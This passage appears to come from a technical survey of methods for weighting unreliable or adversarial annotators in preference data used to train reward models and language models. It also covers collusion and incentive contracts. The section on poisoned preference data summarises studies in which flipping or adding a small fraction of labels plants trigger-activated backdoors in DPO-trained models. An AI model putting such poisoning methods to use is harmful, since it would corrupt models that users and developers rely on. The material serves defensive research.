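Each gap is the current reward of the item the worker chose minus that of the item they rejected. If a worker's three comparisons have gaps of 1, 1 and −1, the third choice goes against the current rewards. With κ at about ¼, this worker's trust is 1 / (2 × 0.75) = 0.67. Someone who made the opposite three choices would get −0.67. Three labels are very little evidence, so BoRaEM also adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls the trust of such workers towards zero. Here it would reduce 0.67 to 0.29. With the trusts held fixed, BoRaEM finds the best rewards by solving a set of linear equations.

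Shejole and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, every solution the M-step can converge to is close to that step's best solution. How close depends on how well one trust value per worker and one reward per item can fit the step's targets. The theorem covers only the M-step, and the full algorithm, like Dawid and Skene's, can still converge to a solution far from the best one.

Its conditions are also far from practice. All rewards must lie within 0.1 of zero, so two items' rewards differ by at most 0.2, and even a perfect worker picks the better item at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must be many times the number of workers multiplied by the number of items. The larger of the paper's two real datasets would need well over 37 million comparisons to meet this condition, but it has 250,249.

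In that dataset, FaceAge, 4,091 real workers judged which of two people in photographs was older. It has 9,150 photographs, and the people's true ages serve as the answer key. BoRaEM put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, Crowd-BT 79.17% and plain Bradley-Terry 79.01%. The small differences are unsurprising because the dataset's creators had already used known-answer items to remove spammers. On a smaller dataset, in which 624 real workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, Crowd-BT scored 70.02%, BoRaEM 69.59% and plain Bradley-Terry 68.04%. BoRaEM's clearest advantage was speed. It took about 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

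Reliability estimates made more difference once Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the real workers. Some spammers chose at random, some always clicked the same side and some reversed their answers. As the spammers' share of the FaceAge crowd rose from zero to 44%, plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated sharply, while BoRaEM and two related signed-trust methods held up best, with Crowd-BT just behind them. In fully simulated data with few comparisons and no workers who reversed their answers, plain Bradley-Terry did better than the methods that estimate trust. Those methods also have to learn a trust value for each worker, and the estimates are mostly noise when each worker has given only a few labels.

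BoRaEM still needs an assumption to distinguish the right ranking from its reverse, in which all rewards and trust values have the opposite sign. It starts every worker's trust at 0.8, which assumes that most workers are honest. Chen and colleagues used known answers to set the starting values for Crowd-BT.

### Annotators who never label the same pair

Crowd-BT and BoRaEM rely on different workers having seen some of the same items. Language-model training removes this overlap, because responses are usually freshly generated and may each appear in only one pair. An item's reward then depends on a single label, which fits equally well whether the worker's trust value is positive or negative.

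A neural reward model restores the connection between annotators who label different answers, because it computes every score from the same parameters. Suppose Ada and Ben label separate sets of answers about medicine. Training on Ada's labels changes the parameters, which changes the model's predictions for Ben's pairs. If Ben's choices usually match those predictions, his estimated reliability goes up.

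The catch is that Ben is now being judged against the reward model's current predictions, which may be wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, examine this problem in TriTrust-PBRL, a method that learns a neural reward and a signed trust value for each annotator by gradient descent. Every label moves the annotator's trust in proportion to

(y − σ(α × d)) × d

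where y is 1 if the annotator picked A and 0 if they picked B. For an annotator whose trust is zero, on a pair where the model has A ahead by 2, a label for A contributes (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 and a label for B contributes −1. Coin flips cancel out, so a random annotator stays near zero. If luck has carried their trust up to 0.5, a label for A adds 0.54 and a label for B takes away 1.46, which on average brings it back down.

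Now suppose the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order, so that d is −2. An honest label for A then contributes −1. If the model misranks enough pairs, honest annotators end up with negative trust, and the model then learns the opposite of what they say. This reinforces the error and makes annotators who reverse their labels look reliable.

Hosseini and colleagues prevent this by initializing the reward model's last layer to zero. Every gap d is then zero, and because the formula above multiplies by d, no annotator's trust can change at first. All annotators begin with equal trust, so the first update to the reward is close to ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the pooled labels. On a pair with a true gap of 2, three reliable annotators and one reversed annotator together pick A 69% of the time. Pooling their labels gives a gap of 0.80, which is too small but has the right sign. As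 the gaps grow, the trusts begin to separate, and the reversed annotator's labels start to count in the right direction. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, the pooled gap is −0.80, and the same process learns a reversed reward and treats the reliable annotator as the reversed one.

Simulations support this. Each simulated annotator labelled 256 pairs that no other annotator saw, and a run counted as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. With three reliable annotators and one reversed one, all 200 runs that started from zero were correct, compared with 36% of those that started from large random rewards. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, no run that started from zero was correct, while the random start, which is less influenced by the majority, was correct in 62.5% of runs.

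The team then tried all 66 ways of dividing ten annotators into reliable, random and reversed ones. Starting from zero gave the right orientation about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Random annotators made little difference except near a tie. When the initial gaps were around 0.5, roughly what a network with default settings produces, at least 92% of runs were still correct in the mixtures tested with a reliable majority.

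Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the rewards and trusts, apart from their scale and the mirror image, if shared comparisons link all the annotators in a chain. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, which is meant for annotators who share no comparisons. If Ada labels only medical answers and Ben only poems, and little of what the network learns about one carries over to the other, then the poems can have their own mirror image, because reversing both Ben's trust and the scores of all the poems would fit his labels just as well.

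### Trust values in simulated control tasks

The main tests of TriTrust-PBRL use simulated robots instead of language models. An annotator compares two recordings of a robot's behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the robot trains to raise its reward, producing new behaviour to compare. An early mistake in the reward can therefore affect which behaviour the annotators see later. All the annotators in these tests were formulas, usually three reliable ones and one that gave reversed or random answers.

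With one of the four annotators reversed, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time on a task where a robot arm sweeps an object to a target. An agent trained on the true reward reached 100%. PEBBLE, the standard method that TriTrust-PBRL builds on, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. When the fourth annotator was random instead of reversed, the differences were much smaller.

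RIME was at a disadvantage here because it looks for individual bad labels without considering who gave them, and Hosseini and colleagues say it was not designed to handle consistent reversal. A closer comparison is with the correctness channel in the same reward network. On a walking task with two reliable annotators, two random and one reversed, signed trust reached a score of about 950. The correctness channel learned more slowly, levelled off at around 850 and fell to about 700 near the end. Both formulas describe these particular annotators equally well, so the difference probably comes from how the training behaves. The result covers only one task and one mixture of annotators.

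With signed trust alone, an annotator whose trust has only partly fallen still influences the reward, so the method adds a second weight that shrinks the influence of low-trust annotators faster. Without that weight, the score on the walking task plateaued at around 550 because the two random annotators were still adding noise.

A reversed annotator was sometimes more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons on the walking task, two reliable annotators and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the random annotators with a reversed one raised the score to 533, because the method could flip that annotator's labels and use them. The replacement improved the score in three of four such tests, but the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

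A real saboteur has no reason to be so consistent. When the simulated adversary reversed a random half of its labels, its learned trust value settled near zero, and when it reversed a quarter, the value was slightly positive. Both are sensible for random reversals. But TriTrust-PBRL gives each annotator a single trust value across all subjects, which leaves it vulnerable to an attacker who lies on only one topic. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

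### A weight for every label

The RE-PO method of Cao and colleagues brings the correctness channel into language-model training. It works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model itself supplies the probability p that a label matches the noise-free preference. From p and the annotator's reliability q, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this particular label is correct:

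w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Early in training p is near 0.5, so a label from an annotator with q = 0.9 gets a weight w of about 0.9. Later, if the model gives the response that the same annotator chose a probability of only 0.12, w falls to 0.55. If that probability is 0.002, w is 0.02. Training then moves p towards w, so a label with a weight near zero counts as evidence for the response the annotator rejected. RE-PO re-estimates the annotator's reliability as the average of w over their labels, adjusting the estimate a little with each batch. The same steps work with other training losses once the loss is converted into a probability.

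One prompt in the dataset asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14, with nothing else in the answer. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number and then rambled through a series of invented exercises, while the rejected response gave the number and a one-line explanation. RE-PO assigned that label a weight of 0.037, which seems right.

Cao and colleagues prove that these updates recover an annotator's true reliability from any starting value if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. That is a big assumption, because the training is meant to produce that match. They also tested the estimates with a small language model, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and reversing a known share of them, and found that the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. They concede that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence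 to wrong labels, so they start with models that have already had instruction training.

Their largest gains come from an experiment without identified annotators. Two datasets based on UltraFeedback, a collection built with AI feedback, don't record who gave each label, so the team treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for the language model Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. On this measure, label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain without identifying suspect ones, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training loss.

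These gains come from discounting labels that are unlikely under the language model, since with only one annotator the method can't learn whom to trust. The gains also depend heavily on the starting value of q. For Mistral-7B with DPO, a starting value of 0.9 gave the 35.5%, but 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, which removes well over half of the seven-point improvement.

A more relevant test used MultiPref, where RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each of 227 real annotators. The adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were about the same with a different AI judge. Most annotators received reliabilities close to 1, but some received much lower ones, even when the team changed the starting value. Nobody checked whether these annotators were careless or had unusual tastes.

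### Estimating reliability before training starts

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a preprint from July 2026, estimates annotators' reliability before training the language model, so it doesn't judge them by the predictions of a half-trained model. Its method, RGPO, first runs Dawid-Skene on pairs that several people have labelled, where the possible answers are A, B or a tie. An annotator's reliability is their chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible answers. RGPO then discards the pairs it infers to be ties and trains the language model on the rest, using DPO or a similar method.

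During training, each pair also has a weight that depends on how strongly reliable annotators agree. RGPO calculates the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote splits evenly, and sets

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − entropy) + 1)

A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50, so a contested pair still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one. In one example, four annotators split two to two over which of two lists of ways to keep food warm was better. RGPO labeled the first list the winner because of small differences in the annotators' estimated reliability, though the question may not have an answer. Harsher weights didn't help, though. When the team used 1 − entropy directly, which gives an evenly split pair no weight, Llama-3-8B's adjusted win rate was 35.5%, the same as for plain DPO.

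With the formula above, the win rate on MultiPref was 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, RGPO raised the score from 43.7% to 46.6%. Results for a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, were mixed. The adjusted win rate rose by about one point with DPO and by seven points with SimPO, a variant of DPO, but the Arena-Hard score with DPO fell by one point.

Most of the improvement over DPO came from the Dawid-Skene step. Without the weights, RGPO still reached 37.5%, but without Dawid-Skene it reached only 35.8%. It is less clear that better knowledge of the annotators was responsible, because the step also removed about a fifth of the training pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while averaging the votes equally classed 12% as ties. Training time per pass also fell by about a fifth, which the preprint attributes partly to the weighting, but the smaller dataset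 accounts for the drop almost exactly. The researchers tested a simpler filter that removed labels whose annotators said they were unsure. It reached only 36.1%, but it removed just 4% of the labels. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes.

RGPO also improved most results on HelpSteer2, but its reliability scores there may not describe actual people. The dataset doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers treated the first label in each list as the work of one annotator, the second as the work of another, and so on.

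MultiPref identifies its annotators, and RGPO and RE-PO estimate very different reliabilities for the same 227 people. RE-PO scores most of them close to 1. RGPO's scores average 0.646 and mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8, with the lowest going mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. The scores differ partly because RGPO includes ties as a third answer, so guessing would score only 0.33. RE-PO also starts everyone at a high value and compares their labels with a language model's predictions, while RGPO compares them with other people's labels. A developer who dropped everyone below 0.7 would lose only the few lowest-scoring annotators under RE-PO, but probably more than half of them under RGPO.

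## When coordinated annotators defeat reliability estimates

All of these methods estimate annotators' reliability from their agreement, either with one another or with a model trained on everyone's labels. But annotators who coordinate can agree without reading the responses. They may then get higher reliability estimates than honest annotators, even when the honest ones are in the majority.

### Three colluders against five honest annotators

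Suppose eight annotators label thousands of pairs, each with one correct answer. Five work independently and are each right 70% of the time. The other three toss one coin for each pair and all give the label that matches the result. Estimation starts from the majority vote, with ties broken at random.

When the colluders' label happens to be right, they need only two of the five honest votes for a majority, and the vote goes their way 98% of the time. When their label is wrong, two honest mistakes still give them a majority, and the vote goes their way 65% of the time. On average they match the majority vote on 81.8% of pairs, while an honest annotator matches it on only 64.4%. The log-odds rule turns these apparent accuracies into weights:

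colluders: 3 × ln(0.818 / 0.182) ≈ 4.5

honest annotators: 5 × ln(0.644 / 0.356) ≈ 3.0

The colluders now outvote the five honest annotators even when those five all agree, so the colluders decide every pair from the next round on. Each later round scores every annotator mainly against the colluders' answers.

| | From the majority vote | One round later | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colluder's estimated accuracy | 82% | 97% | 100% |
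| Each honest annotator's estimated accuracy | 64% | 52% | 50% |
| Colluders' total weight | 4.5 | 10.1 | no limit |
| Honest annotators' total weight | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The final answers are right on 50% of pairs, no better than chance. Plain majority voting would have been right on 67%, and the five honest annotators alone on 84%.

The model fits the data best when it rates the colluders as accurate, so a better starting point wouldn't solve this. It assumes that annotators err independently. Three independent guessers would all agree on only one pair in four, but the colluders agree on every pair. If they are always right, their agreement needs no explanation. The honest annotators' agreement with each other 58% of the time, instead of 50%, must then be a coincidence, but a much smaller one. Treating the colluders as accurate rather than as guessers makes the labels about 3.6 times more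 probable for each pair. Over 100 pairs that factor exceeds 10^55, and collecting more labels only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

The reliable-majority condition holds comfortably throughout. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, the honest annotators score 0.4 each and the colluders 0, for a total of 2. Three independent coin-flippers would have done little harm, since the method would soon have given them almost no weight and returned to nearly 84% accuracy. Even two colluders can take over this crowd, but they need a few more rounds.

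Majority voting limits the damage because three coordinated annotators never get more than three votes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) makes the general point that voting is more robust to violations of the Dawid-Skene assumptions but wastes the experts' knowledge when the assumptions hold. Voting may lose little accuracy in ordinary work. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li (2019) found that it beat most of the more elaborate methods when items had at least five labels and most workers were good.

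### Attacks on crowdsourced answers

Attackers can do more harm by choosing their answers than by answering at random. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) added simulated malicious workers to two real datasets and compared eight aggregation methods. Against workers who simply gave wrong answers, Dawid-Skene was one of the two most robust methods, although most methods collapsed once attackers made up 40% to 50% of the crowd. But it was one of the most vulnerable to workers who lied only about selected tasks. Overall accuracy rose as these workers joined because they answered every other task correctly, so a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the attack.

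When the simulated attackers knew the aggregation method and everyone else's answers, a much smaller share of attackers could drive accuracy to zero. The most resistant method overall was a neural network that doesn't calculate an explicit reliability score for each worker. Extra labels also helped, since accuracy held up better on the dataset with 20 answers per task than on the one with three.

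In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied numerical ratings, which resemble the strength ratings that some preference interfaces collect. The methods they attacked alternate between two steps, as Dawid and Skene's does. The first step takes a weighted average of the ratings for each item, and the second gives more weight to workers whose ratings are close to those averages.

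In one dataset, 38 real workers had rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. When malicious workers made up 10% of the crowd, each targeted text had one malicious rating and ten honest ones. The average squared error on those texts reached 93.69, or a typical shift of about 9.7 points. To move a plain average of eleven ratings that far, the malicious rating would have to differ by about 107 points from the average of the others, so extra weight probably accounted for part of the shift. In a test with 20% malicious workers, those workers did end up with higher weights than the honest ones, because they answered normally wherever they had little chance of changing the result.

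One of the two defences that Fang and colleagues propose, the median of weighted averages, sorts an item's ratings from low to high, divides them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. With ratings of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 90, equal weights and three groups, the group averages are 11, 15 and 54, so the result is 15, while a plain average gives 26.7. This defence weakens as attackers' ratings fill more of the groups. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the squared error was still 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees. The defence also helps little when annotators only choose A or B, because the middle group then nearly always contains the majority's label.

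The influence-based defence removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the error further, but it requires knowing that an attack is under way and how many attackers there are. An honest expert who often corrects the crowd also has a lot of influence, so a developer who overestimates the number of attackers may remove the most valuable workers.

Later experiments confirmed that coordination does more harm than carelessness. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) added simulated colluders to four real datasets. Like the three colluders above, these workers all gave the same randomly chosen label. Dawid-Skene and GLAD, which also models item difficulty, withstood independent random spammers but lost a lot of accuracy to the colluders. Giving less weight to workers who answer many tasks improved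 all the methods tested, probably because the simulated colluders answered every task. A ring with an ordinary workload would avoid this penalty.

### Poisoned preference data

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so other annotators can't outvote a false one. *SAFER* (2025), a paper that looks for safety-related features inside reward models, reviews attacks that needed very little false data. In one study, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor in language models trained with DPO, a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In another, reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model despite conventional defences. *SAFER* also reviews attacks that biased or degraded the reward model with similarly small changes.

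The changes can carry through to the final language model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator reverses labels. The trained model wrote unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. Standard evaluations can miss this because their prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

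The same paper reports that in PoisonBench, a set of tests for poisoned preference data, the effect of poisoning grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data. Raising the share from 1% to 2% would then increase the effect about as much as raising it from 2% to 4%, so the first few false labels matter most. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that small amounts of poisoned data in PoisonBench reduced helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It also reports that larger models are not inherently safer and often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

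Theoretical results are more reassuring, at least for some attacks. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds false comparisons to make the trained model follow a chosen policy (a complete pattern of behaviour). *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites this analysis as showing that such an attacker may need a large set of false comparisons. The two findings are compatible because an attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour everywhere has to outweigh honest labels everywhere, while few honest labels are likely to cover an obscure trigger.

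Such an attack may take only a few people. MultiPref has 227 annotators, so an average one supplies 0.44% of the labels, more than the 0.3% in one of those studies. This comparison is too pessimistic because an ordinary annotator can't freely choose which pairs to label. Still, ten average annotators could together poison 0.5% of the dataset by giving false labels only about one time in nine, which would lower their accuracy from, say, 90% to about 81%.

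### Looking for groups

Agreement between pairs of annotators can show collusion that a single reliability score doesn't. In the example with three colluders, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is 0.16 between two honest annotators, 0 between an honest annotator and a colluder, and 1 between two colluders. If everyone erred independently, no set of individual skills could produce all three numbers.

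Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use such patterns of agreement to separate honest annotators from colluders. Under the Dawid-Skene model, a few numbers per annotator determine every agreement rate that involves an honest annotator, while the rates among colluders can take any value. The method looks for annotators whose agreement rates can be explained by these few numbers. It needs more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible labels, so a choice between A and B requires at least five.

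Agreement rates can't show which group is honest, so the developer has to either assume that the larger one is or know one annotator who can be trusted. Once the developer has decided which group to trust, the method merges the suspects' labels into a single vote. In the example, an unweighted vote among the five honest annotators and the colluders' merged vote is right 79% of the time. If the method then estimates that the merged vote is right only half the time and ignores it, accuracy returns to 84%.

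Traganitis and Giannakis tested this with simulated adversaries who all gave the same wrong answer on some of the items. As the number of adversaries grew, Dawid-Skene lost accuracy faster than majority voting, while the grouping method was usually more accurate than both. With one trusted annotator, the grouping method could work even when most of the crowd was dishonest. But in a test where adversaries imitated ordinary annotators and corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and missed the attack.

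In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) estimate each annotator's skill from their agreement with several others and discard the most extreme results. If the current estimates for the five honest annotators are right, re-estimating one of them gives a skill of 0.4 from agreement with each of the other four and 0 from agreement with each of the three colluders. Dropping the three lowest and three highest of these seven values leaves 0.4.

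The method's formal guarantee doesn't extend to three colluders among eight annotators. Ma and Olshevsky show that if tasks go to random members of a large crowd, the method can tolerate a share of adversaries of roughly 1/(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of annotators. That share shrinks very slowly and is still 16% for ten billion annotators. In tests on 17 real datasets with added adversaries, the method did best on all but one, where the ordinary workers themselves seemed unreliable. On several large datasets, it coped with nearly half the crowd being corrupt.

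### When reliable annotators are a minority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a developer can get good results even if most annotators collude, provided the developer also rates some items personally. Annotators rate the quality of items from 0 to 1, and the goal is to find the best fraction β of the items. At least a fraction α of the annotators are reliable, and the rest may do anything, including coordinate with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

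The guarantee allows the chosen items to be slightly worse on average than the true best ones, by at most ε. With as many annotators as items, it holds with at least 99% probability if

ratings per annotator ≥ C / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the developer ≥ C′ × log(1 / (αβε)) / (β × ε²)

where C and C′ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Neither amount grows with the size of the crowd, so a developer with a million annotators needs to rate no more items than one with a thousand.

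Suppose 40% of annotators are reliable, the developer wants the best half of the items, and ε is 0.2. Leaving out constants, the developer must rate about 160 items and each annotator about 20,000. If only 20% are reliable, the developer's number rises to about 200, but each annotator's rises eightfold. Steinhardt and colleagues say that annotators could probably rate fewer items, but that the developer's number is close to the minimum possible. For now, the result shows that recovery is possible, but the method is not practical for an annotation project.

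Without the developer's ratings, the problem has no solution when α is below one half. Colluders could copy the reliable group's behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. Both groups would then be equally large and equally consistent, and the annotators' ratings alone could not show which group was reliable. This generalises the mirror-image problem in Dawid-Skene, and the developer's own judgement again distinguishes the two groups.

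The proof starts from a table in which each annotator's row marks the items that person would put in the top fraction β. Reliable annotators agree about which items are best, so their rows should be nearly identical. At most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, so a developer could in principle rate a few items and check each group against those ratings.

Annotators rate so few of the items that two of them will probably have none in common, so the method can't compare their rows directly. Instead, it fills in the whole table at once, choosing the entries that best match the observed ratings while limiting the table's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which restricts how varied the rows can be. This limit lets the method combine information across annotators and smooth out individual errors.

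Because all the rows share the same limit, it also gives colluders their only way to influence the reliable rows. The hardest part of the proof bounds that influence. The developer then rates a random sample of items, and the method averages the rows that score best on them. A colluder's row can be included only if the items it lists as good score well in the developer's own ratings.

The reliable annotators must make independent errors and, on average, prefer an item that the developer considers substantially better. They may be harsher or more lenient than the developer. Noisy judgement weakens the guarantee. If items are simply good or bad, a more general version of the theorem limits the loss of quality to 2ε when reliable annotators are always right, 3.5ε when they are right 70% of the time and 6ε at 60%. The developer's ratings must also be independent of the attackers, so Steinhardt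 and colleagues collect them after everyone else's.

"Reliable" here means agreeing with the developer. If the aim is to learn what a divided public thinks, the procedure would select the people who share the developer's view.

### Making collusion more expensive

Random assignment makes it harder for a ring to act together. Ma and Olshevsky's guarantee for large crowds relies on it, as does Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem. If ten of 200 annotators collude and three randomly chosen annotators label each pair, the ring has a majority on only 0.66% of pairs. With five labels per pair, that falls to 0.09%. If annotators could choose their own tasks, the ten could all label the pairs they cared about. Random assignment helps less when each pair gets only one label, because a single colluder then decides it, but the ring still can't choose which pairs it gets.

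These figures assume that each account belongs to a different person. If each of the ten opens five extra accounts, the ring controls 60 of 250 accounts and has a majority on 14% of pairs with three labels. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes the vulnerability of crowd-based data collection to a lack of control over workers' identities. Tahmasebian and colleagues note that methods for finding fake accounts often rely on information other than the answers, such as IP addresses and connections between accounts. A vendor with verified employees is less exposed to fake accounts than an open platform or a chatbot's feedback button, but verification can't stop real people from colluding.

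A cap on labels per person limits how much influence each identity has, but it is easy to evade without identity checks. In two of the four real datasets that Ueda and colleagues examined, the most active workers tended to be less accurate, and some who answered many yes-or-no questions did no better than guessing. But a tight cap leaves annotators with fewer items in common, and reliability estimates and searches for colluders both depend on that overlap.

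Developers can also look for suspiciously similar labels, which *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists as a way to detect colluders. In the example, two honest annotators agree on 58% of pairs, so the chance that they match on 20 in a row is about 1 in 54,000. But a crowd of 200 contains 19,900 pairings of annotators, so at least one such match would still occur by chance about a third of the time. With 30 shared items, it would almost never happen. Real items vary in difficulty, though, and good annotators will all agree on the easy ones. Shared mistakes are better evidence of collusion, but finding them requires some known answers.

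A developer who finds a suspicious group can keep its members and limit their influence instead. An aggregation method that models dependence, such as the one Balasubramanian and colleagues developed for AI judges, can count near-copies as little more than one opinion. This is appropriate for colluding annotators and for strangers who paste in the same AI's answer. But if people reached the same unusual view independently, it discards real evidence of how many people hold that view.

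## Paying annotators by checking some of their work

A developer can use statistical methods to try to repair labels after collecting them, and can also give annotators a financial reason to supply better ones. This won't stop a saboteur, who can forgo the money.

Reading two long responses takes time and attention, and the employer sees only the resulting label, which looks the same whether or not the annotator read them. Economists call this moral hazard. The employer can learn little about any one person's effort from the trained model, because it learns from everyone's labels at once. In the coin-flipping model of Liu and colleagues, the fraction η of pairs that an annotator reads with care now becomes the annotator's choice. Annotators choose the η that best balances expected pay against effort, so the employer has to make a high η worth choosing.

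### A bonus for passing ten checks

Suppose a batch contains 200 pairs, and reading them all carefully takes effort that the annotator values at $20. The developer hides ten pairs with known answers in the batch and pays a $22 bonus to anyone who gets at least eight of those ten right. Careful reading gives the right answer to each of these pairs 95% of the time, and a coin flip does so 50% of the time.

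| Share of pairs read with care | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | $1.20 | $0 | $1.20 |
| 50% | 45.2% | $9.95 | $10.00 | −$0.05 |
| 86% | 90.6% | $19.92 | $17.20 | $2.72 |
| 100% | 98.8% | $21.75 | $20.00 | $1.75 |

Full care raises the chance of the bonus by about 93 percentage points, so it beats guessing if the bonus is at least $20 divided by that increase, or roughly $21.40. With a single known-answer item, care would raise the chance by only 45 points, and the bonus would have to be at least $44.44.

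But the annotator can also read some of the pairs and guess the rest. The annotator's best choice here is to read about 86% of them, because reading the other 14% would cost $2.80 in effort and add only $1.83 to the expected bonus. Raising the pass mark to nine, with a bonus of $23, makes reading every pair the best choice. An annotator who does so would then miss the bonus through bad luck 9% of the time, instead of 1%.

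### Pay per item and the number of checks

The developer could instead pay $4.50 for each known-answer item the annotator gets right. Reading another 1% of the batch carefully then adds just over 20 cents to expected pay and takes effort the annotator values at 20 cents, so the annotator does best by reading the whole batch. An annotator who answers by flipping a coin would still collect $22.50 on average, but the developer can take a similar amount off the base pay if the base pay is large enough.

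This is a linear contract, while the bonus with a pass mark is a two-level contract. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the employer can see η directly. With n checks, the employer's payoff falls short of that ideal by an amount proportional to

linear contract: 1 / n

two-level contract: 1 / √(n log n)

They also prove that no contract of any form can close the gap faster than 1/n. The gap exists because annotators dislike risk, so an employer has to compensate them for the chance that careful work goes unrewarded. This compensation is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay, which falls steadily as the pay is averaged over more items. Under a two-level contract, more checks would make a fixed level of care almost certain to pass, but annotators respond by taking less care until they are only just above the pass mark, so some risk of failing remains.

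The example shows the same pattern. The two-level bonus that varies least while still making full care worthwhile has a standard deviation of about $6.20 with ten items and about $4.10 with forty. Under pay per item, the standard deviations are about $3.10 and $1.50. If the formulas held exactly from 100 checks upwards, cutting the gap to a tenth of its size at 100 checks would take 1,000 checks with a linear contract and about 5,400 with a two-level one. But the formulas leave out constants, so a developer can't use them to work out which contract is cheaper with only ten checks.

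For an annotator who cares only about average pay, the linear contract reaches the ideal with a single check. Someone who does many small batches probably comes close to caring only about average pay, since good and bad luck average out over the weeks.

A pass mark gives the employer more control than a linear contract over how much effort annotators choose, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). It sets a standard, and annotators who want the bonus will stay near or above it.

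### Expert review, known answers and asking again

The number of checks also depends on how much each one reveals. An expert can label some of the same pairs, the developer can plant known-answer items, or the same annotator can judge a pair twice without being told. Liu and colleagues call this last method self-consistency monitoring. In their model, the chance of passing a check is

½ + ½ × c × η

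where c measures how informative the check is. For a known-answer item that careful people get right 95% of the time, c is 0.9. For expert review, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p is the share of people who prefer response A and p_e is the chance that the expert picks it. For repeated pairs, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time.

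The table shows roughly how many checks it takes to distinguish an annotator who reads every pair from one who reads 80% of them, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. These numbers are for an expert who chooses like a random member of the population.

| Check | Passes with full care | Passes with 80% care | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer item | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Expert, on pairs that split people 82 to 18 | 70% | 66% | 1,400 |
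| Expert, on pairs that split people 66 to 34 | 55% | 54% | 26,000 |
| Same pair again, careful people repeat 99% of answers | 99% | 89% | 60 |
| Same pair again, careful people repeat 68% of answers | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |

Expert review works well for questions of fact, but on matters of taste a careful annotator may often disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks even an ideal test would need if it knew exactly how people's preferences split on every pair. On three of four preference datasets, it needed 100 to 500 checks to bring its errors down to a reasonable level. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert with time to review several hundred could label pairs directly instead, but the expert's labels would also need checking.

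Known-answer items avoid this problem by using only pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, so they provide little information about how annotators judge close calls. An annotator who skims each pair, answers the obvious ones and guesses the rest would pass nearly every check. The effort model doesn't account for this because it assumes an annotator takes the same care on every pair.

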